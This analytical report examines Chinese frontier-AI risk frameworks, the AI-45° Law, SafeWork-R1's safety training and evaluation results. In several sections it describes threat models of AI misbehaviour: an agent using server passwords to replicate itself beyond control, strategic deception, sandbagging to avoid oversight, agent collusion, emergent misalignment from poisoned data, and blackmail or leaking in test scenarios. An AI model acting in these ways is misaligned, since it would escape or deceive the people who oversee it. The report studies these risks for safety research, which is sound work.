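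Most of the Beijing items have a counterpart among the seven. The report covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It adds persuasion and collusion between AI agents, but has no separate heading for power-seeking. Some of the counterparts match only loosely. The Beijing signatories objected to any system that could improve itself without approval, while Shanghai AI Lab, in its summary of tests, describes uncontrolled AI research as a model appearing to pursue its developers' objective while secretly optimising for another. A model that openly improved itself without approval would cross the Beijing line but might pass a test for secret aims.

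The February 2026 update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, comes closer to the Beijing concern because it examines how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. But it covers only five risks and omits biological and chemical ones.

### A threshold worked through

Self-replication is an example of how the method works. Shanghai AI Lab defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), the application code around them and the software environment they run in, and the copy has to run.

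This is the enabling capability. The threat source would be the model's propensity to undermine control. The environment could be a company that gives the agent passwords to its rented servers so that it can install software updates on them. With all three in place, the agent could use the passwords to install itself there.

The scenario requires all three. Without the passwords, the agent has nowhere to put the copy, and without the skill, it fails partway through. If it has both but no inclination to escape control, it never starts on its own, though an employee with a grudge could still instruct it to spread. The threat source would then be a malicious person, and the danger would be misuse. Training the model never to replicate on its own initiative would address the original scenario but might do nothing to prevent this misuse.

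The unacceptable outcome is loss of control, which the framework's web page describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A single stray copy that an engineer deletes the same afternoon would not meet that description. Under these definitions, unauthorised copying is the threat scenario and belongs to the yellow line, and the red line is crossed only when nobody can stop the copies.

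The Beijing signatories set their red line at an earlier point than the framework does, when a model is able to copy itself without approval. A model that showed this ability in a test would have crossed their line but could still be in the framework's yellow zone. The framework's later red line makes a red result rarer and gives developers more room. It also relies on developers to recognize, while there is still time to act, whether they can delete a copy.

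### What each zone requires

The lines divide models into three risk zones, and each zone carries instructions for the developer:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards have adequately reduced the risks |

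Suspending a model after a catastrophe would be of little use, so a developer has to place it in the red zone before the red line's outcome happens, based on tests that suggest the outcome is within reach. A red result is therefore a prediction, and a developer under commercial pressure will have arguments for treating it as yellow.

Shanghai AI Lab writes "development and/or deployment", which leaves open what to suspend. The right choice depends on where the threat comes from. Withdrawing a model from the public removes most of the risk that outsiders will use it to attack computer networks, provided nobody steals the weights. It may achieve little if the danger is that the model will copy itself, since the model could do that from the developer's own servers during training or testing. A developer that stopped only deployment would comply with the wording in both cases.

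The suspension also ends once the developer has adequately mitigated the risks, so a model can leave the red zone, unlike a weapon banned by treaty. This is probably a more realistic rule than a ban for a general-purpose system, because its developer can retrain or restrict it, whereas a chemical weapon has no harmless version.

These instructions are difficult to follow for a model that anyone can download. Thirteen of the 18 models in the 2025 report are what the laboratory calls open-source, including those from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot limit who runs them or strengthen the safeguards on machines it doesn't own. It can suspend work on a successor, but people can still use the released model. The zones are therefore useful for open models mainly if the developer tests each model before releasing it.

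### Who decides, and with what numbers

Because the framework is a guideline, the developer normally decides whether its own model has crossed a line. In the 2025 report, the laboratory instead judged other developers' models and none of its own. It could not make OpenAI or Alibaba act on the results.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which followed its September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposes that developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those IDAIS had earlier proposed in Beijing. An international body could eventually set standards for checking this, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. This arrangement is stricter than the framework because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the framework a model stays green unless someone finds a reason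 to move it.

Concordia AI now tests models independently of the companies that make them, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In August 2026 it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". As an outside monitor, it can publicise such crossings but has no power to suspend a model.

None of the three zone definitions contains a number. The underlying tests produce scores, and the framework's web page mentions scales for severity and likelihood, but "manageable" and "adequately mitigated" call for judgement. Shanghai AI Lab sums up most of its tests with a row of six dots, which only rank the dangers. Two filled dots, as for cyber offence, put a danger in the green, and three, as for persuasion, put it in the yellow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the thresholds now in use across the field, including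 those in companies' own safety frameworks, as largely qualitative or based on capability.

A numerical threshold would make it harder to move the line after seeing the result, but it would not remove the need for judgement. If a developer promised to act when a model solved half the problems in a test of hacking skill, somebody would still have to show that a model that solved 49 percent was unlikely to enable a serious attack.

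The zones are harder to use when results are uncertain, because the framework's instructions depend on knowing which zone a model is in. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory wrote that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that firmer claims would require more detailed work. A cautious developer could cite that finding to justify applying the yellow safeguards until someone had ruled the danger out, while a less cautious one could cite it to justify carrying on as if its model were green.

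### Where the framework replaces the 45° line

The laboratory presents its evaluation as "guided by" the AI-45° Law, but a model's zone depends on which threat scenarios it could bring about, not on the angle of its development or its distance from the 45° line. In this respect the framework replaces the 2024 geometry.

A developer can therefore satisfy either one and fail the other. If it doubles its model's general capability and does nothing for safety, it has broken the law, but the model is still green if it cannot complete any of the threat scenarios. Another developer might follow the law by improving safety and capability in exact proportion, yet end up with a yellow model because a new skill lets it complete a cyberattack it could not complete before.

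The framework also drops the upper limit on safety, since it has no zone for excessive caution. A model far above the line is rated green, and its developer has no duty to speed up.

The framework also assesses each danger separately, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. The tests measure different kinds of things. Capture-the-flag, an exercise from computer security, tests skill by having a model break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The tests of biological knowledge measure both what a model knows and how often it refuses to share it. The sandbagging test checks whether a model underperforms on purpose to avoid oversight. If a high safety score for cyber offence only reflects a lack of hacking skill, a developer could not move up the 45° line on that danger by making a more skilful model.

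Shanghai AI Lab keeps part of the earlier approach. It measured general capability on 12 benchmarks, covering skills such as coding, mathematics and reasoning, and it reports safety scores that readers can compare with the results. It can therefore say whether newer models are becoming safer or less safe, which is the law's original concern. But it does not assign collusion between agents to a zone, because it holds that nobody can assess a systemic risk from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone. Fraud by a group of agents depends on how they interact, which a graph with one point for each model cannot show.

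Zhou kept closer to the law in his own talk at the July 2025 conference. According to Concordia AI, he proposed grading AI from L1 to L5, with matching safety standards. A system at L4, which he called the "Architect", would surpass 99 percent of human experts in many fields. It would need "evolutionary" reflection, the level of the extended causal ladder at which safeguards adapt. Safety still has to rise with capability under this scheme, but in steps, so a developer would need to know only its system's level.

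## Whether training can improve safety and capability together

The AI-45° Law assumes that developers can make a model safer without making it less capable. If every gain in safety reduced capability, a developer whose model sat below the 45° line could reach the line only by giving up capability. Researchers can show that improving safety without this loss is possible with one model and a few tests, and nearly all experiments so far have tested only that. Showing that it remains possible for frontier developers competing with rivals who skip safety work is much harder.

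The Shanghai AI Laboratory has offered both a theory, the Causal Ladder, and a trained model, SafeWork-R1, in support.

### The Causal Ladder, rung by rung

Judea Pearl's ladder of causation ranks questions by how much a person must know about causes to answer them. On the association rung, someone who has watched a barometer for years can say that rain tends to follow when the needle drops. On the intervention rung, they ask what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down by hand. Past readings aren't enough to answer this, because the weather moved the needle in all of them. On the counterfactual rung, a farmer who lost his hay in yesterday's rain asks whether he would have saved it by cutting it a day earlier, which requires reasoning about events that never happened.

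Yang and colleagues match each rung with a layer of safety methods:

| Pearl's rung | The laboratory's layer | Main methods in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Approximate alignment | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervention | Intervenable | Learning from human or AI feedback, controllable generation, mechanistic interpretability, adversarial training |
| Counterfactual | Reflectable | Value reflection, world models, counterfactual interpretability |

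In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate examples of good answers. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data, such as someone's private records, without damaging the rest of what the model has learned.

The intervenable layer is meant to let people trace a model's reasoning and correct it while it runs. One method in this layer is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI system rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Controllable generation steers the output towards a requested style or unstated standards, such as avoiding insults. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers change a model's internal features or weights and watch how its behaviour changes. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks so that it learns to resist them.

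In the reflectable layer, value reflection means that a system deliberates about its choices and which values matter in them. A world model predicts the effects of an action so the system can compare them with those of alternatives. Counterfactual interpretability traces a decision to its causes. Yang and colleagues also want models to check one another's reasoning.

They add five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Perception trustworthiness means a system observes the world accurately, and reasoning trustworthiness means people can verify its logic. Higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. In 2024 they put Llama, Qwen and the laboratory's own InternLM at the perception level, and OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level because it checked its answers against safety policy as it reasoned. These levels are separate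 from the five that Sun and colleagues later made by splitting the ladder's top rung.

Yang and colleagues propose a taxonomy but report no experiments, so they do not show that a model gets safer as its developer moves up the layers.

### How far the comparison with Pearl holds

The comparison fits some of the methods well. Switching off one feature of a model and observing the result is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and using a world model to compare the action taken with one not taken is counterfactual reasoning.

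Other methods do not fit their layers well. Unlearning is on the bottom layer, but its aim is counterfactual, since the model should behave as if it had never seen the data. Learning from feedback is on the middle layer, but it relies on records of which answers people preferred, and those are associations. Zhou had put this kind of training on the bottom rung in his speech five months earlier, so the boundary between the layers does not seem firm.

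The paper also shifts between two meanings of intervention. Sometimes it means that the AI system answers causal questions, as a reasoner on Pearl's ladder would, and sometimes it means that people intervene in the system. A system can have the second property without the first. For example, people can easily intervene in a thermostat, but it can't reason about causes.

The bigger difference is that Pearl's rungs follow a logical order, because data from a lower rung cannot in general settle a question on a higher one. No such logic guarantees that a reflectable model is safer than an intervenable one. A model that can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently can also work out how it might have escaped notice. Training a model to reflect always adds capability, but it adds safety only if the model uses the skill well. The AI-45° ladder rests on the assumption that safety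 and capability improve together, and the evidence for this has to come from trained models.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The laboratory published SafeWork-R1 in July 2025. It built the model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images. The training method, SafeLadder, relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a reward system scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

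Rules can score a mathematics answer, but not the safety of a reply about self-harm. The laboratory therefore trained three "verifiers", models that score other models' answers:

- The safety verifier learned from 45,000 examples that combined images and text, along with other data. Annotators sorted answers into six categories, one of which was unnecessary refusal, and the laboratory added 20,000 ordinary harmless queries so that the verifier would not reward excessive caution.
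- The value verifier gives a verdict of good or bad. It learned from about 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of moral or social situation.
- The knowledge verifier marks down lucky guesses. It treats a correct answer as a bad one if the model reached it with low confidence.

The pipeline has four steps, which do not correspond to the three layers of the Causal Ladder. In the first step, the model learns to imitate long, worked-out reasoning, much of it from more capable models.

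The second step is the one that matters most for the law, and it has two stages. The laboratory first trains general capability alone, then trains safety, values and general capability together. It chose this order because it had found that models tend to forget safety training when they go on to complex tasks. It also expected a more capable model to understand risky requests better. The reward for each answer is a weighted sum:

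Total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task score

The task score covers safety, ethics, accuracy and following instructions. The laboratory kept the weights on comparable scales so that no part would dominate. A model that refused everything would do well on harmful requests but lose the helpfulness reward on harmless ones. The training algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the average for that question:

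Advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of the model's answers

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far one update can move the model from its previous version.

The third step rewards brevity, because reasoning models often write harmful material in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe. For general questions, the algorithm sorts the sampled answers into a shorter and a longer half. Each shorter answer gets a bonus equal to 2.5 percent of the longer half's average reward, and each longer answer loses 2.5 percent of its own reward.

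In the last step, the model learns to search the web and to state how confident it is. Across four sets of questions, the share of answers that were wrong but confident fell from 43 percent for the base model to 8 percent, while accuracy rose from 26 to 43 percent.

### What changed between the base model and SafeWork-R1

*SafeWork-R1* gives these scores, in percent, with higher scores better throughout:

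| Test | What it covers | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Requests whose safety depends on the picture | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Text and images that are harmless apart but risky together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest | Answering harmless questions that look harmful | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Adversarial questions about values, in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 |
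| MMMU | Expert knowledge, with images | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Olympiad | Competition problems | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| GAOKAO-MM | Chinese university entrance questions | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| IF-Eval | Following exact instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The laboratory measures safety by the average score on the first four tests, which rose from 63.4 to 89.2. Its average for values rose from 49.9 to 64.9, and its average for general capability from 61.2 to 68.9. The 46.54 percent gain in safety reported in the abstract must be relative to the starting scores, because no average in the paper rose by that many points. On a graph of safety against capability, gains of 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in capability would form a line at about 73 degrees, though the angle means little without common units.

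The capability average leaves out IF-Eval, the one general test in the table on which the model got worse. The laboratory describes the result as "no significant drop", yet the failure rate on exact instructions nearly doubled, from 13.7 to 25.1 percent. Counting IF-Eval as a sixth test would shrink the average capability gain from 7.7 points to about 4.5. Olympiad problems alone account for half of the original gain. On one values benchmark, the model got better at judging and classifying moral situations, but its score for responding to them fell from 75.7 to 70.9.

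Even without these reservations, the table's comparison of SafeWork-R1 with its base model would not be a good test of the law's assumption. SafeWork-R1 also received extensive reasoning training that the base model had not had, and that training could have raised capability by more than the safety training lowered it.

A definition in *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to be safe, makes the problem clear. Let J₀ be a model's reasoning score just before safety training and J₁ its score just after:

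Safety tax = J₀ − J₁ if the score fell, and zero otherwise

Suppose general training had raised the base model's score from 61.2 to a hypothetical 73, and safety training had then lowered it to 68.9. The tax would be 4.1 points, although the laboratory's table would still show a gain of 7.7. The laboratory did plot the scores of intermediate versions, and it reports that safety and capability rose together, which is evidence against a large tax. But the safety stage also included general training, which could have offset a loss from the safety training. To measure the tax, the laboratory would have to train a second model with the same computing power and general data but no safety data, and it reports no such experiment. It does compare training with and without the step that favours brevity, and the version with that step did better on safety and values.

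The closest substitute is one of three further models in the paper's appendix. The laboratory built it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which could already reason at length, so it skipped the first step. Harmful responses fell from 62.0 to 0.2 percent on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, and from 21.8 to 0.5 percent on HarmBench, a similar test. The model lost 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 on a mathematics test, but gained 7.1 on a mathematics competition and 8.6 on programming. This is the laboratory's best evidence for the law's assumption because the safety gains were very large and the capability losses small, although general training continued here too.

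### How much the tests can carry

The laboratory that trained SafeWork-R1 also chose the tests and, in some cases, supplied the system that judged the answers. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), it used its own safety verifier to classify answers as harmless. By that measure, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless answers in 90.2 percent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 60.6 percent for the base model. The same verifier had been used to reward the model during training, so the model had been trained to score well with it. When the laboratory's staff read some of the dialogues, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

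An outside check could also catch reporting errors. For the smallest model in the appendix, the laboratory reports a gain of 23.4 points on MSSBench, but the scores beside it, 51.7 and 65.1, differ by only 13.4. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the training.

The evidence that the model has an "intrinsic safety mindset" is weaker. The laboratory measured the mutual information between the model's internal state and a safe reference answer, which is how much one reveals about the other. It found sharp peaks at certain words, often "remember" or "avoid". This is association on Pearl's ladder of causation, and to show that the peaks make the answers safer, someone would have to suppress them and see whether the answers became less safe.

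Most of the safety tests ask whether a model refuses a harmful request, adds a suitable warning or makes an acceptable moral judgement. The laboratory's example of a safety "aha moment" is an answer about balance in snowboarding that reminds the user to wear protective gear. None of the tests in the table examines whether a model would copy itself, hide its abilities from testers or attack a computer network on its own, which are the dangers behind the red lines. A large gain in refusals is therefore worth having but provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that benchmarks miss risks in new domains and tasks because test conditions differ from real use.

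### When safety training costs capability

Other researchers have measured a substantial loss of capability from safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) takes models that had become less safe during reasoning training and trains them again on safety data. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset that teaches models to refuse harmful requests outright, made them safer but cut reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points for LIMO. A second dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety. A developer choosing between these datasets would have to trade safety against reasoning ability, contrary to the law's assumption that the two can advance together.

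These results and the laboratory's can both be true. *Safety Tax* applies safety training last and by itself, whereas SafeLadder mixes it with practice on general tasks. Mixing may prevent the loss in scores, but the safety training still uses computing power that a rival could spend on general training alone, perhaps ending up further ahead.

Safety training may weaken reasoning partly because of the examples it uses. Developers usually take these examples from another model or from human writers, so they differ from what the model in training would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a method that rewrites the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent on the DirectRefusal dataset and by 21.2 percent on another, while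 maintaining safety. Reasoning also declined more when the examples differed more from the model's own output. If this difference is the main cause, better data could prevent much of the loss.

It is less clear whether any method can remove the safety tax entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several remedies, including merging the weights of different models, and finds that a slight loss remains. But the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which excludes a tax of zero. The definition in *SAVeR²* allows the tax to be zero.

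Like SafeLadder, several newer methods reward answers that a program or model can check. *SAVeR²* adds a step that selects training questions of moderate difficulty. *SafeGRPO* (2025) applies such rewards to versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters and reports that safety improved while general capability held steady. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) has a model work through structured checks before it answers. It raised both safety and helpfulness in two small models, and the larger model's general score barely changed, from 66.39 to 66.81. These results make it harder to argue that improving safety always reduces capability. However, most of them come from models far smaller than those at the frontier, and holding capability steady falls short of the law, under which capability should advance along with safety.

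Over-refusal is another possible drawback. A model that refuses anything alarming will score well on tests of harmful requests but be annoying to use. XSTest checks for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. SafeWork-R1 answered more of these questions than its base model did, even though it also refused more harmful requests. The scoring was lenient, though, because it counted any safe answer short of a full refusal. The laboratory also noticed that the model tended to add more warnings to its replies.

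*ReSI* (2026), a later proposal that cites SafeWork-R1, treats a small trade-off between safety and capability as normal. It accepts a gain in safety only if the model's compliance with harmless requests falls by no more than three points, which is a sensible limit. Some of the data used to choose between versions overlap with the final tests, so the published results may overstate how well the method works.

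### Safetywashing

Safety and capability can also appear to improve together when only capability has improved. If a safety test mostly measures capability, a more capable model will appear safer even if its developer did no safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this misrepresentation "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on capability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They scored each model's capability using the single combination of test scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other. Two capability tests had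 a correlation of 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test with a correlation near that figure is hard to tell apart from a capability test.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions across social groups | 33.2% |
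| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A developer who tested only TruthfulQA could train a larger model and report that truthfulness had kept pace with capability, as the law requires, even though the model had probably become worse on the sycophancy test. The type of question used within a single test can matter just as much. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, have a correlation with capability of 76.8 percent when the questions contain enough information to answer them, and −37.3 percent when they are ambiguous. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for citing scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result.

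The GPQA benchmark is the most awkward case for the law. Researchers studying how people might supervise superhuman AI use it in safety experiments, but Ren and colleagues found that its scores have a 77.7 percent correlation with capability. The Shanghai laboratory uses a version of it to measure SafeWork-R1's capability. If a developer used GPQA to measure both safety and capability, the two scores would be identical and would always fall on a 45-degree line.

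A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, whatever the reason. But that improvement would have come with greater capability anyway, so it can't show that safety research is catching up. Ren and colleagues want researchers who create new safety tests to report how closely the scores track capability.

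Safetywashing might explain some of SafeWork-R1's gains. Doing well on SIUO takes reasoning, because a model must notice when a picture and a question are dangerous in combination, and the laboratory says that better reasoning supports safety. But safetywashing can hardly explain the results of the DeepSeek version, which almost stopped giving harmful answers while its science score fell slightly.

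### What later work found

Later tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, gave more mixed results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared up to 22 models' results on four agent-safety tests with their scores for general knowledge. Knowledge correlated with success at ordinary tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1) but had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). Models with more knowledge were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, but this correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40.

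They also found that safety scores can easily mislead. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of records it flags that are actually unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. It rated Llama-3.1-8B safest, though that model was among the weakest of the 18 compared on general science.

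Claims of a trade-off need the same caution. Wang and colleagues found that, among seven models, those better at refusing harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a study of a few models could support or refute the law by chance.

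The answer is clearer when skill and judgement are measured separately, as *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) does for eight agents that operate phones. General ability correlated at 0.906 with producing any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing a safe one. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general score (53.0 and 52.8 percent), but in the cases where they acted, Claude Opus 4.6 made safe choices 88.0 percent of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4 percent.

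So capability alone does not make a model's choices safe, and it may create new dangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. But deliberate work on safety seems to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, finds that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability far more than general gains in capability would predict. Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between companies' models, even after adjusting for the models' knowledge. They caution that this does not establish a cause, but it is what one would expect if safety depended heavily on how each developer trained its models.

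## What evaluations say about safety keeping pace with capability

Zhou's complaint was about AI as a whole, so checking it requires testing many developers' models in the same way, more than once. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have both attempted this since July 2025. Their results support him more on some kinds of safety than on others, and part of that support comes from how they built their safety scores.

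### The laboratory's tests of July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models from seven developers, all available by 10 July 2025. It ran three of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. No model landed in a red zone. The other results depended on the danger:

| Risk | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
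| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between agents | No zone |

The doubt about biology came from tests of what models knew about hazardous biology and how readily they shared it, which put them in the yellow zone. They were in the green zone for finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Persuasion was in the yellow zone because most models could shift the opinions of people or other models through conversation.

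These zones show how close the models of mid-2025 were to specific dangers, but not whether safety was keeping up with capability. To assess that, the laboratory plotted safety scores against capability. It reported that newly released models were scoring gradually lower on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, and asked other researchers to pay attention to the decline.

The capability score is a composite. For each benchmark, the laboratory rescaled the results so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1:

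Rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

It then averaged the rescaled scores, giving half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks in the field being tested, such as computer security. On a set of programming olympiad problems, for example, scores ranged from 3.3 to 62.9 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's 27.7 percent was 24.4 points above the lowest score in a range of 59.6 points, so its rescaled score was 0.41. If a later model solved every problem, Claude's rescaled score would drop to 0.25 although Claude had not changed. The composite can therefore rank models tested together, but it can't show how much capability rose between reports.

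### What a falling safety score measured

The comparison for cyber offence is the easiest to follow. CyBench is a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. The laboratory gave each model one run at each task, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. It defined safety as whatever remained after subtracting the model's successes:

Safety score = 100 − percentage of tasks solved

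DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved ten tasks, more than any other model, and scored 75. Llama-3.1-8b solved none and scored a perfect 100. The laboratory's tables also allow a comparison of older and newer models from the same developer, with graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) standing in for capability:

| Developer | Older and newer model | Science score | Cyber safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o4-mini | 50.0 → 77.8 | 82.5 → 77.5 |
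| DeepSeek | V3-0324, R1-0528 | 69.7 → 69.7 | 90.0 → 75.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5-32b, Qwen-3-32b | 49.5 → 68.2 | 97.5 → 82.5 |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-70b, Llama-3.3-70b | 45.0 → 50.0 | 97.5 → 92.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet (both without extended reasoning) | 67.7 → 72.2 | 80.0 → 77.5 |

Safety fell in all five pairs, but in the first three only the newer model reasons at length. The Meta and Anthropic pairs don't differ in this way, and their drops of two tasks and one task could be due to chance, since each model was run only once. Extended reasoning seems to have made more difference than the model's age. Qwen-3-32b solved two tasks with reasoning switched off and seven with it on.

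The laboratory concluded that AI agents face an "inherent trade-off" between capability and safety in these exercises, but the trade-off comes from the test's formula, which lowers a model's safety score for every task it solves. If hacking skill grows along with general skill, the safety score has to fall. A developer could raise it only by making the model worse at hacking or by making it refuse.

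The score is still useful as a measure of the damage a model could do for an attacker if nothing stopped it. In 2025 the models had a clear limit. Nearly all the tasks they solved had taken the fastest human team under 11 minutes, with two exceptions at 42 and 132 minutes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos later became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which would give it a safety score of zero under the laboratory's formula. The Forum describes the latest models' performance as in line with long-term trends, not a sudden jump.

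The falls in persuasion and collusion scores probably have a similar explanation, at least in part. Changing someone's mind and running a fraud with other agents both take skill, so a more capable model will tend to do worse on a test that counts success as danger. Such results show that dangerous abilities grew along with general ability, but they provide much less evidence about whether developers' protective measures were getting better or worse.

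### The update of February 2026

Seven months later Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5, covering 13 models available by the end of January 2026. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and seven open models. None had been in the earlier report, so the two reports don't show how any single model changed.

The zones are also less prominent than they were. The laboratory's 2025 overview table listed a zone for each experiment. The 2026 table has no zone column, and the new abstract doesn't classify any model as green, yellow or red, so a developer can't tell from either one which zone's instructions apply to the 13 models.

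Several of the new findings concern how a model's safety can deteriorate after its original training. The laboratory studied emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of bad training data makes a model dishonest on unrelated subjects, and found that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the data was enough. Reducing the share of bad data made models only marginally more honest. Reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection to agents that drift into unsafe habits as they expand their memory and tools. More encouragingly, the laboratory found that taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, might not make an agent less safe.

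These experiments show a limit of the 45° graph. If a customer's data can make a model dishonest, or an agent's behavior can drift while it works, then the safety score at release describes the model only at that time. Developers would have to keep measuring safety to know whether the model's position on the graph was still accurate.

The report also tests remedies. In the best case, one cut opinion-shift scores, which measure how far a conversation moves a participant's view, by 62.36 percent with no loss of general capability. The laboratory was testing how well models persuade other models, and it describes the method as training against "persuasion vulnerabilities", so the method seems to make a model harder to sway. That would protect an AI agent from manipulation but do little for a person talking to a persuasive chatbot. Meanwhile, newer reasoning models were significantly better at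 persuasion than the previous generation.

For cyber offence, the laboratory had one team of AI agents attack a system and another repair it over repeated rounds, which made the defenders better at fixing weaknesses. Finding a weakness takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. The CyBench formula counts that skill entirely against safety, even though this experiment used it to make systems safer.

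### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. The capability and safety scores match the two axes of Zhou's graph more closely than the laboratory's zones do.

Concordia AI summarised the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The summary does not include the formula for the index, but it places a model on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. This definition shows that high capability with low safety is the worst combination on the index.

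An invented formula shows what follows from combining the two. Suppose risk is capability multiplied by the share of safety that is missing:

Risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A model that scores 50 for capability and 80 for safety has a risk index of 10. A successor that scores 75 for capability and the same for safety has a risk index of 15. If its developer raises safety to 84, the index is 12, still a fifth higher than the first model's. Safety has to reach about 87 for the index to stay at 10. The index can therefore rise whether safety falls, stays the same or improves, and a reader needs the separate capability and safety scores to tell which happened.

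Over the year, the highest index recorded for any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemical risks. These are cumulative maximums, so one reckless release raises them permanently, however careful other developers become. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four domains. Indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose and then fell in three of the domains, while those for xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control and those for Tencent's Hunyuan rose sharply in biological risks.

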